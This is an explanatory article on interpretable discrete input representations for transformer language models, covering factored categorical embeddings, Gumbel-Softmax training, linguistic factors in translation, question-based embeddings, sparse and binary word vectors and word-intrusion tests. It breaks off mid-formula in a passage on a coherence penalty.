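# Interpretable discrete input representations for transformer models

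## Token embeddings and their discrete replacements

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Because the network computes with numbers, it first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of real numbers learned during training. Embeddings work well, but a person can't tell from a list of several hundred decimals that it represents "Tuesday". An interpretable discrete input representation replaces that vector with a few features. Each feature takes one of a small set of values, and a person can find out what a value means by listing the words that share it. Some researchers choose the features by hand, some compress an existing embedding table, and some let a model learn its categories while it learns its task.

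### From token to prediction

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one an integer. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (Boué, 2025), which derives the transformer's equations by hand, points out that this integer only identifies the token and has no meaning of its own. If "dog" is number 4,312 and "dogs" is number 977, the difference between the two numbers does not indicate how the words are related.

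The integer t selects a row from a table with one row per vocabulary item and d columns. That row is the token's embedding. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in position t and 0s everywhere else, by the table. The rows start out random or as copies of vectors from an earlier model. During training, the prediction error passes back through the network to the rows that were used, and gradient descent, the standard training method, changes their values slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Ideally, tokens with similar meanings end up with nearby vectors.

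The embedding then becomes the starting value of a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head multiplies the stream at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then adds a weighted average of the values to the stream, which moves information between positions. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and passes its vector through two matrices with a non-linear function between them. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream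 into one score per vocabulary item.

A transformer with its layers removed has only the embedding and the unembedding, so it can use only the current token to predict the next one. Elhage and colleagues give the example of predicting "Obama" after "Barack". Any prediction that depends on earlier tokens requires attention.

### Why a single coordinate usually means nothing

An individual coordinate of a token embedding usually doesn't stand for anything in particular, such as "plural", because the model would work equally well in rotated coordinates. Let R be a rotation of the vector space, x a vector in the residual stream and W a matrix that reads it. Then Wx = (WRᵀ)(Rx), because RᵀR is the identity. So we can rotate every vector in the stream, make matching changes to the matrices that read from and write to it, and get identical outputs from different internal values.

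In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for "farm animal" and the second for "gives milk", with "cow" at (3, 1) and "horse" at (3, −1). Rotating by 45 degrees moves "cow" to (1.41, 2.83) and "horse" to (2.83, 1.41). Neither coordinate stands for "farm animal" anymore, but a layer can still recover the original 3 exactly by adding the two coordinates and dividing by √2. Nothing in training favors the original, interpretable coordinates. The embeddings, all layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation, as *ARO* (2026) explains.

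Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated every matrix in a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step they had altered to favour no coordinates. The rotations changed the test loss very little from its baseline of 3.02 nats. They also trained models with random rotations built in, which performed as well as the ordinary model.

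The same study started from the observation that in a typical layer of an ordinary model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if all directions are alike. It provisionally attributed this to Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales each weight's update separately and so treats the stored coordinates as special. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter model that showed no special coordinates when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. These coordinates do not help much in interpreting a model. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, notes that researchers have so far described them only as anomalous, without giving them a function.

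Labels also don't transfer between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of the small language model Pythia-70m that differed only in their random starting point. The internal coordinates of any two copies differed by a rotation that looked uniformly random. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, on models far smaller than current ones, but the result is what we would expect from the algebra.

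### Categorical variables and factored embeddings

A categorical variable is a feature that takes exactly one of a finite set of values, with no built-in order or distance among them. Its cardinality, k, is the number of possible values. A one-hot vector of length k records which value the variable has.

By this definition, a token is already a categorical variable whose cardinality is the size of the vocabulary. Its identity is exact but doesn't indicate that "dogs" has anything in common with "dog" or "buses", and factoring is meant to add this information about what tokens share.

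Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, define a factored categorical embedding as m categorical variables of cardinality k, written as m one-hot vectors side by side. Suppose a designer picks three variables with three values each: word class (noun, verb, adjective), number (singular, plural, neither) and subject (animal, vehicle, colour). Then:

- "dogs" = noun, plural, animal = 100 010 100
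- "buses" = noun, plural, vehicle = 100 010 010

The two words have the same values for two of the three variables, and a person can see which two. A token's code is its tuple of values. In vector quantization, a related technique, each discrete value is an index into a learned table of real-valued vectors, called a codebook.

In their experiment on finding names in news text, Friedman and colleagues used the 10,000 most common words and variables that could each take one of 32 values. Their best model had four variables, so each word became a vector of 128 entries, with four 1s and 0s elsewhere. The best ordinary transformer they compared it with also used 128 numbers per token, but each could take any real value.

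### How many codes are enough

Four variables with 32 values each give 32⁴ = 1,048,576 possible codes, or 20 bits. Identifying one of 10,000 words takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. That leaves about 100 codes per word, which seems like more than enough.

With 1,048,576 possible codes, each of 10,000 words can have its own if the codes are assigned carefully. If each word gets its code uniformly at random, some words will almost certainly share one, as in the birthday problem. The words form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so the expected number of matching pairs is about 48. The model cannot distinguish the two words in such a pair, called a collision, at the input. The chance of no collisions is below one in a billion billion.

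The figure of 48 is a reference point rather than a forecast, because real codes are, by design, not uniform. Similar words are meant to share values, which makes them more likely to share all four. Uneven use of the values also increases collisions. If only 16 of each variable's 32 values were used, equally often, the number of codes would fall to 65,536 and the expected number of colliding pairs would rise to about 763. But training can also push two words apart when confusing them reduces accuracy.

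Using more variables would easily solve the problem. With eight variables of 32 values each, random assignment would almost never give two tokens the same values. Friedman and colleagues tried two, four and eight variables on the news task, and four worked best. Losing some tokens' distinct identities may have done little harm there, but the evidence is weak because the search was small, with three random starts per setting.

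### Four things a code can lose

When two tokens share a code, the model can't tell them apart from the code alone. Friedman and colleagues print part of the code table from a model that classifies questions by the kind of answer they call for, and in it "when" and "date" both have the code 7-6-14-6. Sharing a code looks harmless, even sensible, for that task, but it would hinder a model that has to predict the next word. If "Barack" shared a code with "Boris", the model could no longer predict "Obama" from that token alone. Some words lose their identity even before coding, because the same experiments replaced every word outside the 10,000 most common with a single "unknown" token.

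Replacing an embedding with a single categorical variable also loses graded similarity. A person would say that "scalding" is close to "hot", less close to "warm" and far from "cold". A categorical variable can only give two words the same value or different values, and any two different values are equally far apart. Using several variables restores some gradation, because two words can agree on some variables and differ on others. A code with four variables allows five levels of similarity, from no matches to four, while real-valued vectors allow a continuum.

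If the numbers 3, 4 and 90 are coded as three values of one discrete variable, the code does not record that 4 lies between the other two or that it is closer to 3. A rule such as "attend to every smaller number" then has to list, for each value, which other values are smaller. Friedman and colleagues found "less than" hard to express in their system, partly because each attention head pairs each query value with only one key value.

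An ordinary embedding table and its discrete replacement both represent "bank" the same way next to "river" as next to "loan", so attention has to supply the rest of the meaning from context. Ambiguous words are still more awkward for the discrete version, because a variable for subject matter has to take one value. A real-valued vector can lie partly in the direction of finance and partly in the direction of geography, and later layers can use either part. The designer can add a value for ambiguous words or a second variable for the second sense, but this makes the code longer.

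### Training a hard choice

Features written by hand don't need to be trained, but a model that learns its own categories must choose one of k values for every word and every variable. Gradient descent cannot directly improve such a choice.

Suppose a variable can take three values, A, B and C, and the model stores a score, or logit, for each: 2, 1 and 0. The hard choice (the argmax) picks A. If B's score rises from 1 to 1.01, the choice is still A, so the error does not change and the gradient is zero. The output changes only when B's score overtakes A's, and then it jumps. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) states the general result that the derivative of the argmax is 0 everywhere except at the switching points, where it is undefined.

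They and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, independently arrived at the same substitute, which now usually goes by the name Gumbel-Softmax:

yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model currently gives to value i, and log πᵢ is its logit up to a constant that cancels. Each gᵢ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, computed as −log(−log u) with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If one adds this noise to the logits and picks the value with the largest sum, value i is picked with probability exactly πᵢ, so values with low scores are still sometimes picked during training. The softmax replaces the step of picking the largest with a differentiable approximation.

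The temperature τ sets how close the result is to a hard choice. With the noise left out and logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

At temperature 0.1 the vector is practically one-hot, but training there from the start would make the gradients vary widely between draws. The sensitivity of A's share to A's own logit is y(1 − y)/τ, which is 0.22 at temperature 1 and about 0.0005 at temperature 0.1. But when the noise happens to bring A and B level at temperature 0.1, the sensitivity rises to about 2.5, ten times its maximum at temperature 1. Most draws therefore produce almost no gradient, and a few produce a very large one. Jang and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which lowering the temperature brings samples closer to one-hot but increases the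 variance of the gradients. They advise starting at a high temperature and lowering it to a small value above zero. Friedman and colleagues lowered it from 3.0 to 0.01, then switched to hard choices and reported the accuracy of the hardened model.

That last switch, from soft to hard choices, is risky because later layers may come to depend on mixtures, such as a word that is 60% A and 40% B, which vanish when the choice hardens. A variant called straight-through Gumbel-Softmax avoids this by using the hard choice in the forward computation and the soft one only for the gradient. However, the gradient is then that of a slightly different function from the one the model computed.

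Gumbel-Softmax outperformed older methods in its first tests. Jang and colleagues trained small networks to fill in the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, using 20 categorical variables of ten values in each hidden layer. Gumbel-Softmax reached a loss of 59.0 nats, compared with 59.7 for the straight-through variant and 61.1 for the best older method. The networks had two hidden layers and the images were tiny, so the result is weak evidence of how easily a transformer learns good categories for thousands of words.

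### Three senses of "readable"

When someone calls a discrete feature interpretable, they may only mean that people can label its values. For example, a reader who sees "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday" listed under one value might label it "days of the week". Readers can check this from the word lists without running the model.

A stronger claim is that the label matches what the model uses. If later layers respond to that value only because such words tend to follow "on" in news reports, the label describes the words correctly but not what the model uses, and anyone who relies on it to predict the model's behaviour will make wrong predictions. To test the claim, researchers must change the value for one token and check whether the output changes as they predicted from the label. McCann argues that much interpretability research stops short of this test, so a sceptic cannot tell a mechanism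 from a story fitted to noise. McCann proposes setting numerical thresholds in advance, such as a correlation above 0.99 between predicted and measured effects. The standard is hard to meet. McCann's own small model missed the threshold for matching outputs by a factor of 1.74, and it passed the other internal tests more or less by construction.

Discrete inputs alone are not enough to support the strongest claim, that a person can follow the whole computation. If an ordinary transformer receives four one-hot vectors, its first matrix adds up four rows of real numbers, producing a dense vector as unreadable as the embedding that the one-hot vectors replaced. Transformer Programs, the models that Friedman and colleagues train, avoid this by keeping every later variable discrete as well. A feed-forward layer that reads two variables with 32 values each has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a table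 can show everything it does, though a person may read the whole table and still not know what the layer is for. Friedman and colleagues concede that the resulting programs can still be complicated and unintuitive, and for harder tasks they suggest reading a program as a collection of separate feature functions instead of a single algorithm.

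## Features chosen by people: word classes, word forms and yes/no questions

The easiest discrete features to read are the ones that people named before training began. Linguists already label words by word class, number, case, tense and role in the sentence. Translation researchers call these labels factors when they feed them to a model alongside the word. *Sparsely Factored Neural Machine Translation* (2021) traces the practice to a 2007 statistical system by Koehn and Hoang. Sennrich and Haddow (2016) were the first to try it in neural translation, in *Linguistic Input Features Improve Neural Machine Translation*. Their model was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one token at a time, but the same kind of input layer also works in a transformer.

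### One German verb, feature by feature

The German word "läge" means roughly "would lie". It is a form of "liegen", as is "liegt" (lies), but the spellings don't make this obvious, and a model that rarely sees "läge" may never learn that the two are related. Sennrich and Haddow supplied the connection directly. Software labelled the grammar of each sentence, and the model looked up one vector per feature. If both words are the main verb of their sentence, the input looks like this:

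| Feature | "liegt" | "läge" | Values in the model | Length of vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | liegt | läge | 85,000 | 350 |
| Lemma (dictionary form) | liegen | liegen | 85,000 | 115 |
| Word class | verb | verb | 54 | 10 |
| Morphology | 3rd person singular, present | 3rd person singular, subjunctive II | 1,400 | 10 |
| Role in the sentence | root | root | 46 | 10 |
| Place in a split word | whole word | whole word | 4 | 5 |

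The model joins the six vectors end to end, giving the input E₁x₁ ‖ E₂x₂ ‖ … ‖ E₆x₆, where xₖ is the one-hot vector for feature k, Eₖ is that feature's embedding table and ‖ means joining. Sennrich and Haddow kept the total at 500 numbers, the same as for words alone, so that a larger input could not explain any gain. Because the two verbs use the same rows for four of the features, 140 of their 500 numbers are identical, however rare "läge" is in the training data.

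The labels are readable, but the network still receives a dense vector. Sennrich and Haddow also treated each full bundle of morphological features, such as "3rd person singular, present", as a single value, so the two bundles in the table have no more in common at the input than any other two of the 1,400. Separate variables for person, number, tense and mood would let related bundles share values. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) describes that option as still unexplored for models that inflect words, most of which receive the features as extra tokens next to the letters.

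Unlike a fixed table, the labelling software uses the whole sentence to label each word. In "a win like this might be close", it can mark "close" as an adjective. Sennrich and Haddow's baseline translated the word as "schließen", the verb for closing a door, while the system with features correctly translated it as "nah". The labelling software therefore does some of the interpretation of context that the translation model would otherwise have to do, but its decisions may be no easier to follow than the translation model's.

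### What the features add to translation

Sennrich and Haddow measured quality mainly with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences of a translation match those of a human one. They had about 4.2 million sentence pairs for German and 0.6 million for Romanian. In some runs they added synthetic pairs, which they got by machine-translating text from the target language back into the source language. On the 2016 test sets the scores were:

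| Translation | Training data | Words only | With all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German to English | original | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| German to English | plus synthetic | 37.5 | 38.5 |
| English to German | original | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| English to German | plus synthetic | 33.1 | 33.2 |
| English to Romanian | original | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| English to Romanian | plus synthetic | 28.2 | 29.2 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent, except for English to German with synthetic data, where the gain practically disappeared and the score on the 2015 test set fell from 27.5 to 27.1. Sennrich and Haddow suggest that the stronger baseline had less to learn from the features and that the labelling software worked poorly on machine-translated text. Using more features didn't always help. For English to German without synthetic data, word class alone scored 28.9, half a point more than all the features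 together.

Armengol-Estapé, Costa-jussà and Escolano (2020), in *Enriching the Transformer with Linguistic Factors for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, moved the method to a transformer with about 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. They also tried the lemma *instead of* the word, which comes closer to replacing the embedding:

| Input | BLEU |
| --- | --- |
| Word | 34.08 |
| Lemma only | 29.83 |
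| Word and lemma, vectors added | 34.35 |
| Word and lemma, vectors joined | 27.10 |

Dropping the word form lowered the score by more than four points. Adding the lemma raised it by only 0.27, which could easily be due to chance, although the same setup gained 0.79 on a second test set. Joining the vectors scored far lower than leaving the lemma out, perhaps because the wider input led to overfitting. Meaning labels from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary database, lowered the score to 33.66. About 70% of the tokens had no BabelNet entry, so their word class was used instead.

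For English to Nepali, a much harder pair, the lemma raised the score from 3.06 to 4.27, a relative gain of 40%. However, the team's own baseline with a different tokenizer reached 4.38 without any linguistic features.

### Describing a passage with yes/no questions

Grammatical labels carry little information about a text's subject matter. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses yes/no questions as features, such as "Does the input mention time?" A large language model answers every question about a text, and the answers, written as 1s and 0s, are the embedding.

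Each of these embeddings describes a whole passage, which was ten consecutive words in the main experiment. A transformer needs a vector for each token before it has processed the context, so a list of answers about a passage can't directly replace the transformer's embedding table. The method still tests how much information a list of named features can hold.

Benara and colleagues used the answers to predict brain activity. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in about 100,000 small regions of the brain, called voxels. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts. Some prompts told it to draw on neuroscience, and some included samples of the stories. A linear model predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the answers. The researchers shortened the list of questions with elastic net, a regression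 method that sets the weights of redundant features to zero, and in one version kept 29.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured responses on stories that the model was not trained on. This was 26% better than Eng1000, an older readable embedding with 985 features, and 5% better than the language model BERT, but 7% worse than the best version of LLaMA, a larger language model. For one listener, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, slightly higher than the 0.118 from Eng1000. These correlations are all low (0.12 corresponds to about 1.4% of the variance), partly because fMRI data are noisy.

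In a follow-up, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) cut 606 questions to 35 and reported that these predicted fMRI responses 12% better on average than LLaMA. A peer reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) accepts the work as solid but questions the comparison, because LLaMA was clearly better for one of the three original listeners and was given only ten words of context. The reviewer also asks whether 35 numbers distilled from LLaMA would have done equally well, which would mean the gain came from the list being short rather than readable.

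The review also applies the rotation argument to the questions. Mixing the 35 answers by a rotation would change all the weights but leave the predictions equally good. Accurate predictions therefore show that the answers contain relevant information, but not that the brain sorts language by these particular questions.

Singh and colleagues came closer to token-level features in their work on electrode recordings from nine patients, where they asked the 35 questions about single words as well as about the last 1.5 and 3 seconds of speech. Together with acoustic features, the answers predicted the recordings about as well as the language model GPT-2 XL at many time lags. The answers alone were among the weakest predictors, as the reviewer points out.

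### How many questions a reader has to read

A list of 29 or 35 questions is short enough to read, but general-purpose embeddings need far more questions. *LDIR* (2025) puts the usual number at 9,000 to 10,000, and proposes describing a text by its similarity to a set of reference texts instead.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, tried to make each question more informative. They grouped similar texts and prompted a language model to write questions that would be answered "yes" for one group and "no" for neighbouring groups. For example, a question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from sharks and rays, but "Does it live in water?" does not.

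They estimated that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost $244,551. They therefore trained small classifiers to predict the answers from an ordinary dense embedding, for about $41. The classifiers agreed with the language model 96% of the time, so about 400 of the 10,000 answers for each text would differ. The answers are also now predicted from an embedding that people can't interpret.

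In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) arranged questions in four levels from general to specific. The second level had 861 questions, the third 3,462 and the fourth 13,914. The fourth level performed only slightly better than the third, the next best, and left many more shared "yes" answers to read when comparing two texts. To reduce the reading, they replaced each specific question with a more general one that it should imply. For example, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" became "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", although a "yes" to the second doesn't mean quite the same thing. They measured the reader's burden by counting questions, and they acknowledge that a fuller evaluation with people is still needed.

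### Predicting combinations the model has never seen

With named features, a model could handle a new word by recognising its parts. Suppose the training data include "dogs" and "bus" but not "buses". If the next verb's form depends only on number, and its meaning only on which noun is the subject, a model can learn what it needs about the form from "dogs" and about the meaning from "bus". An ordinary embedding table can't help here, because the row for "buses" would still hold its random starting values.

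Arnal, Berenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Hidden Factorial Structure*, tested this idea on artificial data. They gave each value of each factor a fixed random vector and represented a token by the sum:

e(x) = e₁(x₁) + e₂(x₂) + … + eₖ(xₖ)

This is the same as multiplying a factored categorical embedding by a matrix. If the vectors are long enough, a linear map can recover all the factors from the sum. Learning that map could take as few examples as there are factor values in total, which would be 24 for 4,096 tokens built from twelve two-valued factors.

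In the experiments, a feed-forward network learned to predict outputs for 90% of the 4,096 tokens, and the researchers measured its error on the rest. The network generalized well when each part of the output depended on few factors, but failed when every part depended on all of them. For example, if the tokens have six factors with four values each, an output that depends on two factors has only 16 cases to learn. Each case occurs in 256 tokens, so the training data will almost certainly cover them all. If the output depends on all six factors, there are 4,096 cases with one token each, and nothing in the training data determines the answer for a missing token.

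This supports the case for factored inputs, but only under favorable conditions. The network received the correct and complete factors, and the data had no irregular words or idioms. Arnal and colleagues did not test transformers or categories that people had chosen.

### Wrong labels, missing features and ignored ones

A feature that is easy to understand can still have the wrong value, as when a tagger wrongly marks "close" as a verb. Language models make similar mistakes when they answer yes/no questions. Benara and colleagues found that models did barely better than chance on "Is the input about math research?", because they also answered "yes" for papers from other quantitative fields. The label for such a feature should therefore be "the model answered yes", which is less informative than a correct answer to the question.

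Incomplete lists are a more serious problem, and adding more values does not necessarily solve it. Without the word and the lemma, the four remaining features in the German example allow 54 × 1,400 × 46 × 4, or about 13.9 million, combinations, far more than the 85,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Yet "Hund" (dog) and "Tisch" (table) are both masculine nouns, so they get the same code whenever they have the same role in a sentence. The lemma would separate them, but its 85,000 values make it nearly as specific as the word itself, so it is no longer a category that a person can inspect.

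Questions about passages also leave out information. In a small search task, Benara and colleagues scored each method by how high it ranked the right document, with 1 as the best possible score. An embedding of 2,000 questions scored 0.45, while BM-25, a standard keyword method, scored 0.77. A likely reason is that keyword search can match a rare name that none of the questions mention. Combining the two raised the score to 0.80, so the questions added some useful information.

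Experts may not know which features are missing. Singh and colleagues asked 12 researchers how important each of their 35 questions would be for predicting brain responses. The experts' ranking correlated at only 0.31 with the questions' actual usefulness, and they considerably underrated questions about technical terms and cultural references. The figure is uncertain with so few respondents, but it suggests that intuition is a poor guide to which questions to include. A model that learns its own categories, as Transformer Programs do, avoids this guesswork, but its categories don't come with names.

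Most translation systems compensate for incomplete lists by keeping the word as an input. The model can then ignore the named features and rely on the word's dense vector, which a reader couldn't tell from the labels alone. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that a decoder can give low weights to an unhelpful part of its input. Higher BLEU scores show only that the features helped overall. Even the corrected translation of "close" comes from comparing two separately trained systems, so another feature might have caused the improvement. To find out, researchers would have to change only the tag, from adjective to verb, and check whether the translation changes from "nah" to "schließen".

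## Sparse and binary word vectors, and the tests of whether people can read them

People can write readable features, but they don't know in advance which ones a model will need. Sparse coding derives the features from data instead. It turns each dense word vector into a much longer one in which most entries are zero, in the hope that each non-zero entry marks a property that a person can name. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) derives such vectors from counts of which words occur together. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) starts from existing word vectors, so its method works on any embedding table.

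### Building words from shared parts

Sparse coding learns a dictionary of K vectors and describes every word as a weighted sum of them. Let xᵢ be the dense vector of word i, D the matrix whose columns are the dictionary vectors, and aᵢ the list of K weights for that word. Training looks for the D and aᵢ that minimise

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁ ) + τ‖D‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights, so a weight stays nonzero only if it lowers the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Without the third term, training could shrink the penalty and leave the error unchanged by making the dictionary vectors ten times longer and the weights ten times smaller. The weights aᵢ become the word's new vector.

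In the earlier farm example, rotation moved "cow" to (1.41, 2.83) and "horse" to (2.83, 1.41). A dictionary with the vectors (0.71, 0.71) for "farm animal" and (−0.71, 0.71) for "gives milk" gives "cow" the weights 3 and 1, and "horse" the weights 3 and −1. The penalty also makes training favor some coordinates over others, which is why these weights can be readable when ordinary coordinates aren't. A word with weights 3 and 0 has a penalty of 3λ, but rotating the weights by 45 degrees makes them 2.12 and 2.12 and raises the penalty to 4.24λ.

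The −1 for "horse" is still awkward to read, because people usually describe a thing by the properties it has. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) note that someone might describe Pittsburgh by its bridges and erratic weather, but hardly by its lack of a Statue of Liberty. Many methods therefore forbid negative weights. "Horse" then needs a third dictionary vector, (0.71, −0.71), which might stand for "people ride it". That makes three features for a space with two coordinates. Faruqui and colleagues used many more, with ten or twenty features per original coordinate.

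Adding features indefinitely would defeat the purpose. If the dictionary had a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of "cow", representing the word would take a single weight of 3.16. The penalty would then be 3.16, lower than the 4 for the two shared features. If every word had its own dictionary vector, the best code for each word would be a one-hot vector, and no two words would share a feature.

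### Turning the weights into 0s and 1s

Faruqui and colleagues also wanted vectors containing only 0s and 1s, like the hand-written features in older language software. Finding the best such vectors directly is intractable, since 100,000 words with 1,000 features each involve 100 million yes/no variables. Instead, they computed non-negative weights and replaced every non-zero weight with 1, so a weight of 0.01 was treated the same as a weight of 3.

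They compared dense, sparse and binary vectors on seven tasks. One task compares the similarity of word vectors with human ratings, and the other six are classification tasks, such as telling positive from negative film reviews. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Starting vectors | Length before and after | Dense | Sparse | Binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe | 300 → 3,000 | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
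| Skip-gram | 300 → 3,000 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| GC | 50 → 500 | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 → 960 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

Binarizing lowered the score by 0.7 points with GloVe and raised it with the other three. The extra length probably accounts for much of this. When Faruqui and colleagues kept the original length and set every positive entry to 1 and the rest to 0, the average over the four sets fell from 71.0 to 69.0.

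The tasks also tolerate some loss of detail. In text classification, researchers usually average the vectors of all the words in a text and give the result to a simple classifier, so a lost detail in one word rarely matters. Predicting the next word depends much more on exact distinctions between words, so we can't infer from these scores how much performance a transformer would lose with binary inputs.

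In the GloVe version, 91% of the entries are zero, but that still leaves about 270 active features per word. To read the full description of a word such as "bank", a person would have to look through about 270 word lists.

### Many switches or one choice

A binary vector is a set of on/off features, any number of which can be on at once, whereas a categorical variable can take only one value. Binary vectors are therefore better at describing words with several meanings, such as "bank", which can have both a finance feature and a river feature on.

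On/off features are worse than categorical variables for following what a model does next. A table can list all 1,024 combinations of two 32-value variables, but the same 64 entries as independent on/off features would have 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion. The values of a categorical variable also divide the vocabulary into lists that don't overlap, so a reader who has seen all 32 lists has seen every word once, whereas with on/off features the same word appears in many lists.

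### The word intrusion test

Researchers who study topic models, which sort documents by theme, introduced a test in 2009 that others soon borrowed for word vectors. It works like this:

1. Pick one feature and rank the whole vocabulary by its value.
2. Take the four highest words.
3. Add an intruder, a word from the bottom half of the ranking that ranks in the top 10% for some other feature.
4. Shuffle the five words and ask a person which one doesn't belong.

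Faruqui and colleagues asked three judges to find the intruder, the word that doesn't belong, in groups of five words. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The judges were right 57% of the time on 100 questions built from dense vectors and 71% of the time on 100 built from sparse ones.

Subramanian and colleagues then designed SPINE to produce word vectors that are readable in this way. SPINE is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a restricted middle layer. It turns a 300-number word vector into 1,000 values between 0 and 1, then rebuilds the original from them. One penalty keeps each middle-layer feature's average value over the vocabulary at or below a target, here 0.15. That alone would allow a feature to have the value 0.15 for every word, so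 a second penalty adds z(1 − z) for each value z. This term is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1 without forcing them all the way.

The SPINE paper compared its vectors with the original vectors and with Faruqui and colleagues' sparse coding. For each method, three crowd workers answered each of 300 intrusion questions, and the majority answer counted. The accuracy column below is an average over six classification tasks, and the last column is the correlation with human similarity ratings, times 100.

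| Vectors | Intruder found | Accuracy | Word similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, dense | 23.0% | 79.0% | 66.8 |
| GloVe, sparse coding | 28.2% | 81.1% | 66.8 |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68.4% | 82.1% | 64.8 |
| word2vec, dense | 26.1% | 81.4% | 68.4 |
| word2vec, sparse coding | 41.8% | 83.3% | 63.7 |
| word2vec, SPINE | 74.8% | 81.9% | 62.8 |

SPINE's features are far easier to read than those of the dense vectors, which scored barely above guessing, as we would expect if their coordinates are arbitrary. SPINE's vectors do as well or slightly worse in classification, and modestly worse in word similarity.

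Sparse coding scored 71% in Faruqui and colleagues' study but 28% or 42% in Subramanian and colleagues'. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 features whose values varied most in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues drew theirs at random. The judges and the vector lengths also differed. Intrusion scores are only comparable within a study, and a score for features selected by variance is weak evidence about the rest. Subramanian and colleagues' comparison also favours SPINE somewhat, because they tuned it on an automatic measure of how well a feature's top words fit together, whereas Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their sparse coding on word similarity.

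When SPINE was tuned, using 2,000 or more features made the word lists more coherent but severely reduced performance on the tasks, while using 500 made the lists worse.

Neither study gave judges the binary vectors, so neither tested whether people can read binary features one at a time. The test doesn't suit binary vectors, because it needs words ranked on each feature and every word with a 1 ties for first. A fair version would draw four words at random from those with a 1, which would be harder to pass. The word lists that Faruqui and colleagues print for their binary vectors, such as "dress, shirt, ivory, shirts, pants", come from clusters of words with similar vectors rather than from single features, so they don't show that single features are readable.

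The results also depend on how much help the judges get. In *Word Equations* (2020), some judges saw a label for the feature as a hint. With hints, they found the intruder significantly more often for that method's vectors than for a sparse-coding baseline. A good label can help a judge understand a puzzling list, but it also provides a theme to match words against.

### Sparse features inside a transformer

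Research on large language models now commonly uses the same objective, under the name sparse autoencoder. In *Latent Terms* (2026), the loss is again a squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the feature values. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists SPINE among the early examples. Today's versions usually take their input from inside the model, after attention has mixed in the context, so they can describe "bank" in a particular sentence, but they leave the model's embedding table unchanged.

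Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, changed the embedding table itself while the model was learning. Their objection to sparsity is that it limits how many words a feature responds to without limiting which ones. A feature that is active for only "March", "horse" and "refused" is sparse and still unreadable. They therefore added a penalty on how widely a feature's words are scattered. For feature j, with value Mᵢⱼ for token i and rᵢ as that token's whole vector, the main part of the penalty is

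vᵢ = Mᵢⱼ² / Σₖ Mₖⱼ²  c = Σᵢ vᵢrᵢ  spread = Σᵢ vᵢ‖rᵢ − c‖²

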